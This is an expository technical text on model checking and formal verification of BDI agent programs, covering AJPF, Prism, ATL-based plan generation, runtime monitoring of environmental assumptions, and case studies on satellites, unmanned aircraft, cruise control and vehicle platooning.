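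| highest with two cheap bags | 0 |

The second figure is 0.9⁴, because the robot has to wrap and move each of two products in an expensive bag. The third is 0.7² × 0.9², for one bag of each kind. Two cheap bags would give 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, if there were time to use them, so the deadlines must be the reason the figure is zero.

Prism also produces the choices that lead to the highest probability. The robot wraps the more urgent product first, then the other, both in expensive bags, and only then moves them to storage. An existing interpreter may do worse, since the robot achieves 0.6561 only if somebody programs it to make these choices. The figures also depend on the failure rates, which the designer has to supply.

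A second example shows that bad choices alone can make an agent fail. A rover must do experiments at two sites, and its moves never fail. The highest probability that it completes both experiments is 1, but the lowest is 0. The rover may drive to site 1, switch to the other task before doing the experiment, drive to site 2 and switch back. CAN removes a plan after the agent tries it and fails, so the rover can eventually run out of plans. Archibald and colleagues suggest that a fixed schedule where the rover finishes at one site before going to the next would be enough here.

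### What could a rational agent bring about?

The rover has no opponents. When other agents may interfere, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that an agent has a way to succeed whatever they do. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy that guarantees φ. But an ATL strategy can use any physically possible action, whereas a BDI agent acts only on its plans.

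Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, introduced a version called BDI-ATLES for this reason. Its formulas have the form

⟨⟨A⟩⟩_{ω,ϱ} φ

where ω specifies which plans certain agents have and ϱ specifies their goals. These agents must act rationally, in the sense that every action comes from a plan whose guard is true and which serves a goal that the agent still has. An agent without such a plan does nothing.

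Their example is a game on three squares in a row, A, B and C. There is gold on C and a depot on B. The player starts on B and the opponent on A, and the player wins by bringing the gold to the depot. If the player has plans for moving, picking up gold and dropping it, it has a winning strategy. If it has no plans for picking up gold, the opponent may win. In this second case, comparing the ATL formula with the BDI-ATLES formula shows that winning is physically possible but the player's plans are not sufficient.

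To check such a formula, the algorithm adds each agent's remaining goals to the state. It then starts with the set of states in which the player has won and works backwards. At each step, it adds every state where the player has a rational action that leads into the set whatever the opponent does, until there are none left to add. The formula is true if the final set contains the starting state. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of agents and goals, because every combination of remaining goals is a separate state. The logic is also limited to plans that consist of a single action and to agents that can all see the whole environment.

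Yadav and Sardina show that giving the player more plans can never make the formula false, because the player's strategy does not have to use them. This kind of test therefore checks something different from AJPF. The search robot with the faulty MOVE ON would pass it, whatever the order of its plans, because the robot could always choose HUMAN HERE. Passing would mean that the robot has the plans it needs, but not that it will choose the right one.

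### Generating the plans instead

A winning strategy found by a checker in effect specifies what the agent should do. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents ATLantis, a tool that turns such strategies into AgentSpeak plans. The user supplies a model of the environment and the agents, along with an ATL formula for the goal. For each thing the agent might believe about the environment, ATLantis uses the model checker MCMAS to look for a strategy. The strategy becomes the body of a plan, and the belief becomes its guard.

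Léveillé tried this on a game in which two players search for treasure on a grid of four rows and three columns. They have to mine the treasure together, and each can mine only once. They may not know exactly where they are at first. Each player's possible positions are given by a non-empty set of rows (15 options) and a non-empty set of columns (7 options). For two players, this makes 15 × 7 × 15 × 7, or 11,025 combinations. ATLantis generated one plan for each, taking just under five minutes in total. In a trial run, the players found each other and mined the treasure.

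The plans can be no better than the model, which must be deterministic, so it can't include actions that sometimes fail. MCMAS also allows only one agent to be uncertain about its surroundings, so ATLantis models the other player as knowing everything.

Even with a correct model, a generated plan may not work in every situation its guard covers. Under the definition Léveillé uses, an agent counts as able to achieve a goal even if the right action depends on something it cannot see. If MCMAS finds no strategy for an uncertain belief, ATLantis uses a strategy it found for a more specific case.

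The players also switch to a new plan after each observation, so they may carry out only the first step of each. In the trial run, one player wasted a turn trying to move in a direction it could not go. Following its plan to the end would still have led it to the treasure, but a series of first steps from different plans might not. Ruling this out would require checking the finished program.

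## What can be proved when the world cannot be modelled?

A model checker explores only the environment it is given, and nobody can fully describe an earthquake site or an orbit. Engineers who want to verify a machine together with its surroundings often use a hybrid automaton, a graph in which each state has its own equations for quantities that change continuously, such as speed or fuel pressure. Dennis and colleagues consider hybrid automata poorly suited to complicated decisions. The system's values on entering a state depend on the state it has just left, so a checker generally has to handle the whole automaton at once. Engineers often simplify the automaton by replacing the decision-making with a free choice among its possible outcomes, but the checker may then report failures that the real program would avoid.

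A detailed model also has many assumptions about the world hidden in its code. People who rely on the verdict may not know about them, and even the modellers may overlook some. Dennis and colleagues therefore check the decision-making program by itself and state their assumptions about everything else separately.

### From facts to beliefs

Dennis and colleagues replace the usual safety requirement that nothing bad ever happens, □¬bad, with the requirement that the agent never believes that something bad happens, □¬B(ag, bad). Similarly, they replace the requirement that something good eventually happens, ◇good, with the requirement that the agent eventually believes that something good happens, ◇B(ag, good). A checker can test the new requirements on the program's data alone.

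Taken literally, the new safety requirement is too strong for many agents. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of a satellite that should stay on a certain path. Nobody can prove that it always believes it is on the path, because something may knock it off course and its sensors may report this. It is possible to prove that the agent reacts properly. Whenever it believes that it is off the path, it eventually intends to return:

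□(B ¬on_path ⇒ ◇I on_path)

The important requirement is therefore that the agent never chooses what it believes to be bad. Fisher, Dennis and Webster state this as a general rule that if the agent believes achieving a goal will lead to something bad, it does not intend that goal. AJPF cannot check the rule in this form because the believed statement is not atomic. Engineers instead check particular cases, such as □(A(car, accelerate) ⇒ B(car, safe)) for a cruise control.

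One practical argument for this approach is that the agent's choices come from a program with a manageable number of states, whereas no model is precise enough to predict for certain what an action will do in the real world. The program usually checks only whether a sensor reading has passed some threshold, so most of its inputs are yes-or-no statements.

The other argument is that we judge people in a similar way. We generally accept that a person behaved safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice they could. We also distinguish someone who causes danger by accident from someone who causes it knowingly. Checking the agent's choices can rule out the second. Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave the accuracy of the agent's beliefs to other kinds of analysis.

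### Supplying every combination of percepts

Dennis and colleagues describe a method with five steps:

1. Write the agent program and list its inputs, which are all the percepts and messages that can affect it.
2. Model check the program in an environment that supplies these inputs in every combination.
3. Write down what is known or assumed about the real environment as logical formulas, and deduce stronger results from them and from the property checked in step 2.
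4. If the program changes, repeat the check. If only the knowledge of the environment changes, repeat only the deduction.
5. If there are several agents, check each one alone and combine the results by deduction.

Dennis's manual illustrates step 2 with a simple cruise control that responds to two percepts, `started` and `at_speed_limit`. The environment makes a random yes-or-no choice for each percept, so AJPF explores all four combinations each time the environment produces new percepts. If the environment instead imitated a driving simulator, with the car's speed rising by one unit per step until it reached the limit, the program would have only one possible run and there would be no need for a model checker.

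In such an environment, the agent's actions have no effect on what it perceives. The car may accelerate forever without reaching the speed limit, or perceive that it is at the limit before it has moved. The property "if the car accelerates, it will eventually be at the speed limit" is therefore false. To get useful results, Dennis writes requirements of the form "if, whenever the agent does X, it eventually believes Y, then …". The condition is an explicit assumption about the environment.

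The random environment is an over-approximation, meaning it allows everything the real environment can do and more. If a requirement holds for every sequence of percepts, it also holds for the sequences the real sensors produce. This reasoning depends on a complete list of percepts and a random environment that supplies every combination of them.

### Proving that the search robot finds the human

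The search robot example shows how a result about beliefs can support a conclusion about facts. For a grid of nine squares, AJPF verified the property in the first row of the table below. This property concerns only the robot's beliefs, so Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about where the robot and the human really are. In the table, s is the robot, q is any square, and "together" means that the robot and the human are on the same square.

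| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Checked property | □¬B(s, human) ⇒ ◇B(s, at(q)), for every q | A robot that never believes it sees a human eventually believes it has reached each square. |
| Sensors | □(B(s, human) ⇔ together) | The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are together. |
| Motors | □(B(s, at(q)) ⇔ robot_at(q)), for every q | The robot believes it is on a square exactly when it is there. |
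| Stationary human | □human_at(h), for some square h | The human stays on one square, h. |

The conclusion is ◇(B(s, human) ∧ together). In words, the robot eventually finds the human and knows it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the robot never believes it sees a human. By the checked property, it eventually believes that it is on h.
2. By the assumption about motors, it really is on h at that moment.
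3. The human is on h as well, so they are together.
4. By the assumption about sensors, the robot then believes that it sees a human, which contradicts step 1. So at some point the robot does believe that it sees a human.
5. By the assumption about sensors again, they are together at that point.

An automatic prover for temporal logic, the Logics Workbench, reached the same conclusion for the nine squares.

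Step 3 fails if the human can move. Suppose there are two squares, with the robot on a and the human on b. The robot detects nobody on a and goes to b while the human crawls to a. It detects nobody on b either, concludes that the area is empty, and leaves. Its sensors and motors have worked perfectly, and its program still satisfies the checked property. In a detailed simulation, the human might have stayed still only because nobody had programmed them to move. The proof cannot be completed until somebody explicitly states the assumption that the human stays still.

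The assumption about motors is also flawed, because the plan MOVE ON updates the robot's belief about its position before the motors start. The formula for this assumption is therefore false in every run in which the robot moves, even with perfect motors, so the theorem, read strictly, does not apply to these runs. It is enough to make the weaker assumption that whenever the robot believes it is on a square, it eventually gets there. The assumption about sensors needs a similar change, because a percept takes a little time to become a belief. With both changes, the proof works as before.

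One can also replace the stationary human with an assumption about how the human moves. In an example in Dennis's manual, the human moves at random among three of the nine squares, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the robot starts again if it has searched every square without finding the human. According to Prism, the robot finds the human with probability 1. An ordinary check would still report a counterexample, because there is an infinite run in which the robot never finds the human.

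In step 5 of the method, the search robot works with a second robot that lifts rubble. AJPF checks that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, it eventually believes it has sent a message. It also checks that whenever the lifter receives the message, it eventually believes that the human is free. If messages always arrive, these two properties imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. Checking the robots separately avoids exploring every combination of their states.

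Dennis and colleagues also consider a more realistic lifter, which keeps lifting until its sensors report that the rubble is clear. They cannot prove that this robot will come to believe the human is free, because the sensors may never report it. But they verified that if the lifter believes a human is on a certain square, it eventually intends to free the human or believes that the human is free.

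### Satellites in formation

The search robot was written to explain the method, whereas the satellite software came from a project on controlling spacecraft with agents, and its programmers had not planned to verify it. Several satellites in low Earth orbit had to take up positions in a line or a square. On each satellite, a reasoning engine written in a variant of Gwendolen made the decisions, and other software calculated routes and operated the thrusters. An abstraction engine between them turned numbers into statements. For example, if the fuel pressure at thruster x fell below 1, it added the statement `broken(x)`.

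Dennis and colleagues first tested the whole system. In simulation, a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures at chosen moments, and on a physical test rig, people could push the satellites off course. They then used AJPF to check the reasoning engine alone. Every percept had to pass through the abstraction engine, so they could read the list of possible percepts from its code.

The list of percepts was too long to use in full. Eight percepts covered a satellite's possible positions, eight covered the positions to which it might have a route, and three covered thrusters that might break. These 19 yes-or-no percepts alone have 524,288 combinations, so each check used only some of the percepts.

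In the simplest check, a satellite had to take the middle position in a line, its thrusters never failed and it received no messages. There were two assumptions:

- Whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes that it has one.
- Whenever the agent follows the route, it eventually believes that it is in position.

Under these assumptions, the agent eventually believes that it is maintaining its position. AJPF verified this in 10 seconds, visiting 33 states. The environment could supply or withhold only two percepts.

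When all three thrusters could fail, there were eight percepts, which gave 256 combinations. The weaker requirement was that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster. The check took 1 hour 19 minutes and visited 16,609 states.

| Agent | Requirement, in each case under assumptions about planning or replies where needed | States | Time |
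|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, no failures | It eventually believes that it is maintaining its position. | 33 | 10 s |
| Satellite, three thrusters can fail | It eventually believes this or believes that a thruster is broken. | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Satellite, one thruster can fail | It eventually believes that it is maintaining its position, if the failure can be repaired. | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
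| Satellite that reports to a leader | It reports that it is in position only if it believes so. | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| Leader, one formation | It eventually believes that the satellites have formed a line. | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader, two formations | Whenever it believes that they have formed a square, it eventually believes that they have formed a line. | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Dennis and colleagues ran the study on a dual-core laptop and published it in 2014, so the times would be shorter today. The growth in states is more informative, because adding just six percepts raised the number from 33 to 16,609.

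The checker found cases where the program had no suitable plan, although the software had already been through simulation and physical testing. All involved information that changed quickly. In one case, the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre when it received information that another thruster was broken. In another, a thruster broke again after the satellite had repaired it. The programmers added plans for these cases. In the final program, a satellite that has already aborted drops any belief that the thruster is fixed, and a satellite whose repaired thruster breaks again aborts.

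The second case could easily happen in orbit. To repair a thruster, the satellite switches it to another fuel line. The abstraction engine then waits a while and removes the statement `broken(x)` without checking the pressure. If the pressure is still low, it adds the statement again at the next reading, so a failed repair looks to the reasoning engine like a thruster that worked briefly and broke again.

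*Verifying Autonomous Systems* reports another bug in the satellite software. Fuel escaping from a broken line can push a satellite off its path, and the satellite then has to repair the thruster and calculate a new route. If it received a message to move somewhere else in the meantime, it could try to go to two places at once. The programmers found the bug when they failed to verify that the satellite would always eventually reach its path.

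### Wrong beliefs and missing percepts

These results hold whether or not the agent's beliefs are true. If a programmer had typed the wrong pressure threshold into the abstraction engine, so that it never reported a broken thruster, the satellite would drift away while its reasoning engine still satisfied every requirement in the table. The model checker would not detect the error, because the abstraction engine was not part of the check.

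An agent can also satisfy a requirement about beliefs by ignoring its sensors. Suppose an aircraft may take off only if it believes `runway_clear`. A program that starts with this belief and never removes it passes the check and takes off even when the runway is blocked. We consider a human pilot's decision safe only if the pilot took account of the available information, and this program ignores it.

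AJPF can check for part of this problem, because its operator P refers to percepts. The engineer can add a requirement that links them to beliefs:

□(P(runway_occupied) ⇒ ◇¬B(ag, runway_clear))

Whenever the environment supplies the percept that the runway is occupied, the agent must eventually stop believing that it is clear. The program that ignores its sensors fails this check. A stronger version would also require the agent to drop the belief before taking off. Neither version helps if the sensor is broken and the percept never arrives.

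Assumptions about an agent's beliefs can also hide bugs in its program. One assumption in the satellite study is that a broken thruster never leads to an abort. This is meant to express that the failure can be repaired, but the formula refers to the agent's belief that it has aborted, and the agent's own program adds that belief. If a bug made the program abort after every failure, every run with a failure would violate the assumption. The requirement applies only to runs that satisfy the assumption, so the checker would pass the faulty program. It would be safer to make the assumption about percepts, for example that the thruster starts on its first fuel line and breaks only once. The program would then have to handle that failure correctly to pass.

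The random environment can produce false alarms. In Dennis and colleagues' check of a cruise control, the driver could brake and accelerate at the same time. If a requirement failed only in that situation, the engineer would have to decide whether the counterexample mattered. It might matter even if no driver ever did both, because a faulty sensor could report both.

Removing percepts can instead make the checker miss real failures. One check tested whether the satellite would reach its position despite a broken thruster. The formula covering all three thrusters was too large for AJPF to convert into an automaton in a reasonable time, so the check allowed only thruster x to fail. Its result does not cover failures of y or z. The checks of the leader also left out reports of thruster failure, and none of the checks allowed for corrupted or malicious messages.

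Another restriction does not appear in the lists of percepts. By default, AJPF's random environment changes the percepts only after the agent has acted. Dennis considers this fairly safe if the agent thinks much faster than the world changes. But the check then omits the case where a vehicle enters the runway between the agent selecting its take-off plan and carrying out the first action. With restrictions like these, the environment is no longer a true over-approximation, and a successful check covers only the behaviour they allow.

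### Proofs about sensors and control

One reply to these objections is to verify the other components with methods that suit them. In the cruise control example, Loos, Platzer and Nistor had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to prove that cars do not collide if they follow certain rules about acceleration and distance. Dennis and colleagues then used AJPF to check that their agent accelerates only when it believes that the distance is safe. Neither result is enough alone, because the proof about motion assumes that the driver or program follows the rules, and the check of the agent assumes that the statement `safe` is correct.

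This is harder for sensors that use machine learning, because it is difficult to specify in logic when a neural network should report a pedestrian. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents a way to calculate what the rest of the system needs from the network. The method starts with a model of the other components and the property they should satisfy. It builds a graph of their possible interactions with the network and removes the steps that lead to an error. The remaining graph represents the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network that guarantees the property. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against this condition while the system runs.

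Engineers had to think of the assumptions for the search robot themselves, and they could easily have chosen one that was stronger than necessary, such as the assumption about motors. Calculating the weakest assumption avoids that, but it requires a model of everything except the network, including any parts of the surroundings that affect the property.

### Assumptions that a monitor can check

Engineers who cannot prove an assumption in advance can still detect when it fails. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that nobody can establish an assumption about the environment until the software's deployment environment is settled. They therefore verify the software before deployment on the condition that its assumptions hold, and add a monitor to check those assumptions after deployment.

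Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, applied this idea to AJPF. The engineer writes the assumptions in a small language with three kinds of rule:

- A "when" rule allows one percept only while another is present or absent. For example, the driver accelerates only when it is safe.
- A "before" rule requires one event to come before another.
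- A "cause" rule specifies the percept that must follow an action.

A compiler uses the same rules to generate both an environment for the model checker and a monitor for the running system. The environment leaves out combinations that break the rules, which saves a lot of time. The monitor receives every percept and action and reports the first one that breaks the rules.

| Program | Environment | States | Time |
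|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | every combination of percepts | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control | with assumptions | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Simulated Mars rover | every combination of percepts | ran out of memory | no result |
| Simulated Mars rover | with assumptions | 10,438 | 51 s |

The cruise control had to ensure that once the car has believed it is safe, it always returns to a state in which it believes it is safe or is braking. Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that it could no longer overrule the driver. The changed program fails this requirement if every combination of percepts is possible, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. It meets the requirement under the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. In a simulator, accelerating when it was unsafe could make the car crash,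 and the monitor reported the broken assumption as this happened.

The experiment shows that an assumption can hide a dangerous fault, and that a monitor can reveal when the assumption is false. But the monitor only reported the acceleration and did not stop it. After such a report, the system is in a situation that nobody has verified, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a person or a separate failsafe system should take over. The monitor was fast enough for this, averaging about half a millisecond per event, and it hardly affected memory use. Whether the failsafe could still prevent a crash would depend on the car's speed and distance.

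The rules for the cruise control also exclude normal situations. Under one rule, the car perceives that it is at the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated. The reasoning was that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit, but the main purpose of this program is to accelerate without the driver, so the check leaves out every run in which the cruise control reaches the limit by itself. Another rule requires the situation to remain safe for as long as the driver is accelerating, although the car in front may brake at any time. The monitor would report both assumptions as broken on an ordinary drive, so monitors are useful during testing, when there is still time to correct the rules and repeat the check.

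Under the rules for the Mars rover, the command to open the mast always causes the rover to perceive that the mast is open. The successful check therefore does not cover a jammed mast. AJPF could not complete the check without these rules, so they were not just a way to save time.

No monitor can detect violations of some assumptions. One assumption in the satellite study is that whenever the agent follows a route, it eventually believes that it is in position. However long the satellite has been travelling, it may still arrive, so no observation can show that this assumption is false. A monitor could detect a violation only if the engineers added a deadline. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) therefore describes a monitor for safety assumptions, which are assumptions that something always holds. After each step, the monitor uses an automatic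 solver to test whether the robot's inputs before and after the step, together with its outputs, are consistent with each assumption. If they are not, the robot can begin to recover.

A monitor also depends on the data it receives. Sokolsky and colleagues note that software usually reads its inputs through a library, which may change their format. A monitor built into the software receives the changed data, so the researchers also prove that its alarms correspond to real violations.

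Faulty sensors are a more serious difficulty. The cruise control's monitor receives the same statements about the world as the agent, so if the distance sensor is stuck and reports a clear road, the agent accelerates and the monitor detects no violation. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, observe that monitoring traditionally assumes perfect information, which real sensors often fail to provide. They propose a "rational" monitor, which interprets the information it receives and allows for gaps in it, and demonstrate it in a robotics case study.

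## What has been verified in aircraft, cars and robots?

When engineers check an agent's decisions separately from its surroundings, the evidence for a whole vehicle comes from several methods. AJPF can check the program that makes the decisions. Timing, steering and sensors need other methods, which often work on a hand-written model, and much of the rest is only simulated. The applications below differ mainly in how much of the vehicle each kind of evidence covers.

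### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The safety case for an aircraft takes a competent pilot for granted, but a program that replaces the pilot needs checking. In 2011, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, proposed holding it to the rules that human pilots must follow. In Britain these are the Rules of the Air, a document of about 15,000 words. Some of the rules are ambiguous or depend on notions such as likelihood or another pilot's intentions, so they picked three clear ones:

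- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

They wrote a simple controller in Promela, and Spin confirmed that it obeys all three rules. They then wrote a more capable one in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and checked it with AJPF. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives the formulas for the Gwendolen version:

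□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

Webster and colleagues wanted rules that might conflict, and the two rules about turning do conflict. If an aircraft near an aerodrome is changing its heading when another one approaches head-on, one rule requires a right turn and the other forbids it. In the Promela version, the rule about left turns applies only if no object is approaching. The Gwendolen formulas lack this exception, so the program can satisfy both only if it never holds all the relevant beliefs at once. For example, it could drop `changeHeading` as soon as it starts to avoid the other aircraft.

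*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 23 properties. The agent, called the Executive, takes a simulated aircraft through 11 flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing at the destination. It decides when to taxi, take off or divert, and leaves the details to a route planner and a flight control system. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including the fuel sensor and the sensor that detects other aircraft. Polling stops the subsystems from flooding the agent with information and reduces the number of states.

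Seven of the requirements formalise rules from the Rules of the Air. These rules total about 290 words, roughly 2 per cent of the document. Another 15 concern airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule demands it. Webster and colleagues drew these from interviews with experts. The table shows four of the requirements, where N and M stand for any value.

| Requirement | Property | In words |
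|---|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on. | □(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) | Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency avoidance phase. |
| Do not taxi without permission. | □(B taxying ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) | Whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes that it has clearance. |
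| Pay attention to air traffic control. | □◇B polled(atc) | The agent never stops polling the air traffic control subsystem. |
| Check the fuel before taxiing. | □(A send(planner, enactRoute, taxi, N) ⇒ B fuel(taxi, level, M)) | Whenever the agent orders the start of a taxi route, it has a belief about the fuel level. |

Several of these properties are weaker than the requirements. The intruder formula does not mention turning right, because the study assumes the planner will choose a route to the right. It also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would satisfy it. The study uses the same formula to represent two other rules, the duty to do everything possible to avoid a collision and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. An agent could satisfy the air traffic control formula by polling the subsystem and ignoring the replies. It could satisfy the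 fuel formula by setting off with an empty tank, as long as it believed the tank was empty.

Giving the agent alerts such as `intruderAircraft` was enough to check most of the rules. The rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others depends on distance, so Webster and colleagues also checked it with a simple model of two aircraft flying towards each other. They based the model on a manoeuvre recorded in a flight simulator, and kept only the plans the agent needed to avoid a collision. The property was □¬B separationUnsafe. The agent receives the belief `separationUnsafe` if the distance falls below 500 feet.

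With a fixed sensor range, this model has only one run, so the check is close to an ordinary test, except that the checker inspects every state in the run. Webster and colleagues therefore varied the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre, and the property held at every step. The result covers a single intruder that approaches head-on at a constant altitude.

The other checks used the Executive's own code, which also flew the aircraft, though only in a simulator. In one case, AJPF found that a version of the program violated a requirement, and the programmers traced the error, corrected it and repeated the check. The study did not settle how an agent should choose when the safest action breaks a rule. Later work treated this as an ethical question.

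### Cruise control and the laws of motion

The aircraft study assumed that the planner and flight controls would do their part. For the cruise control, the KeYmaera proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor covers the motion. It shows that a car never hits the one in front if it keeps to three rules:

- It may brake at any time.
- It may choose any speed change within its limits if its distance is safe.
- It may stand still if it has already stopped.

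The distance is safe if the car could accelerate as hard as possible for its whole reaction time and still stop behind the car in front. Let x be a car's position and v its speed, with f for the follower and l for the leader. A is the greatest possible acceleration, ε the reaction time, b the weakest braking that the follower might manage, and B the hardest braking that the leader might manage. The equations of motion then give this condition:

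x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

The left side is where the follower would stop, and the right side is where the leader would stop. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and a reaction time of one second, the follower needs a gap of about 77 metres.

These rules tell a car what it may do but not what it should do. The agent that Dennis and colleagues wrote makes that choice. It tries to reach the speed limit, and it lets the driver take over, except that it will not accelerate unless it believes the distance is safe. AJPF verified this last point for every combination of the agent's four percepts. A second version handles several lanes and follows the British rule of keeping left and overtaking on the right. For this version they verified that the car changes lane only if it believes that doing so is safe:

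□(A change_right ⇒ B safe_right) ∧ □(A change_left ⇒ B safe_left)

The two proofs do not quite match. If the car is moving and its distance is not safe, the rules in the KeYmaera proof require it to brake, but the property checked in AJPF only forbids it to accelerate. A program that held its speed behind a slower car would satisfy the property and eventually crash. The agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing that the distance is safe, but the property does not cover that plan.

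The combined argument also depends on the formula for `safe` being correct. If a programmer left out the term εv_f, the gap in the example would shrink from 77 metres to 35, and AJPF would still report no errors. Dennis and colleagues ran the agent in a simple Java simulation of the cars' motion, not on a road.

### Joining and leaving a platoon

In a platoon, a professional driver leads a line of vehicles that follow automatically at short distances. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016), Kamali, Dennis and colleagues verified the programs that decide when a vehicle joins or leaves. These decisions depend on other vehicles and on time as well as on the agent's own beliefs.

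Each vehicle has layers like those of the satellites. Feedback controllers, written in MATLAB, manage speed and steering, and an abstraction agent passes on statements such as "the lane change is complete" to a decision-making agent in Gwendolen, which also receives messages from the leader. To join in the middle of a platoon, a vehicle goes through these steps:

1. It asks the leader for permission to join in front of a certain vehicle.
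2. The leader tells that vehicle to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres, and then gives permission.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The agent switches on automatic speed control, and the vehicle moves closer to the one in front.
5. At less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader has the gap behind the new vehicle closed to about 5 metres and confirms that the vehicle has joined.

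### Twelve hours for one vehicle's decisions

Kamali and colleagues used AJPF to check a follower's program. The environment supplied every combination of messages from the leader and responses from the vehicle. The table lists some of the properties they verified for a vehicle called f3, with shortened names.

| Property | In words |
|---|---|
| □(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) ⇒ □¬A change_lane | If f3 always has the goal of joining and never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts a lane change. |
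| □(G join ∧ ¬B changed_lane) ⇒ □¬A speed_control(on) | If it always has this goal and never believes that it has changed lane, it never switches to automatic speed control. |
| □(G join ∧ ¬B close_enough) ⇒ □¬A steering_control(on) | If it always has this goal and never believes that it is close enough, it never switches to automatic steering. |
| □(G leave ∧ ¬B leave_agreement) ⇒ □¬A speed_control(off) | If it always has the goal of leaving and never believes that the leader has agreed, it never switches off automatic speed control. |

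They also verified that the joining procedure makes progress. If f3 has asked to join, is not yet in the right lane and eventually receives permission, it eventually starts the lane change.

Each safety property in the table covers only runs in which the agent never acquires the relevant belief. If f3 asks for permission, changes lane at once, and receives permission ten seconds later, it breaks the requirement to wait, but the first property still holds because f3 does come to believe that the leader has agreed. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger formula that would catch this fault by forbidding the lane change until the agreement arrives. For brevity, they give the other safety properties only in the weaker form, so it is not clear which version AJPF checked.

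The property about leaving also depends on the leader. A vehicle should keep its automatic control until it has opened up enough space, but the formula does not mention space. It captures the requirement only because the leader is supposed to agree after the vehicle has reported that the space is there.

The agent verification took around 12 hours. AJPF could not check several vehicles together because there were too many combinations of percepts and messages. It also does not model real time, so it could not determine how long joining takes.

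### Timing the whole platoon

Kamali and colleagues used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, to answer these questions. A timed automaton is a graph with clocks, whose transitions can depend on how much time has passed. They built the automata by hand for a leader and three followers. Each follower has one automaton for the vehicle and another for its agent. The agent's automaton sends and receives messages and commands but has no beliefs, goals or plans.

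Uppaal took less than three seconds to check the properties. One is that whenever a vehicle has permission to change lane, the vehicle it will join in front of has already made space. Another gives bounds, in seconds, on the time it takes to join:

A□(join_completed ⇒ 50 ≤ process_time ≤ 90)

Here A□ means "always, on all paths". A vehicle that leaves takes between 30 and 50 seconds.

These bounds do not match the study's durations for the individual steps, which are 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 seconds each for changing the spacing and closing up. Joining involves one lane change, two changes of spacing and one closing up, so it could take as little as 30 seconds. Bounds of 50 and 90 seconds would follow if a lane change took 20 to 30 seconds and each of the other steps took 10 to 20. Anyone relying on the result would need to check which durations the automata contain.

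### Joining the two results

A theorem connects the checks. Let A₁ and A₂ be the agent programs of two vehicles, V₁ and V₂ the vehicles themselves, and C their communication. A′ is an agent reduced to its messages and commands. V′ and C′ are the vehicle and the communication without clocks. The symbol ∥ means that components run together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". Suppose that

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ and V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, which AJPF checks, and
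- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ, which Uppaal checks.

Then the complete system V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ satisfies both φₐ, the property about beliefs and goals, and φₜ, the property about time.

The argument for φₐ is that removing the clocks gives an over-approximation, since "a reply arrives within three seconds" becomes "a reply arrives eventually". A property that AJPF verifies without clocks therefore also holds with them. Each such property concerns only one agent's beliefs, so the results for the two agents can be combined.

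The argument for φₜ is that the agents compute so quickly that they add no delays, so replacing A by A′ leaves the timing unchanged. This requires A′ to exchange the same messages and commands as the program, in the same order. Kamali and colleagues wrote A′ by hand. To test it, they extracted formulas that describe its behaviour and used AJPF to verify that the program satisfies them. The program and A′ therefore agree on those formulas, but they could differ elsewhere. Kamali and colleagues planned to generate A′ from AJPF's search, as in the two-stage method, which would give a stronger guarantee.

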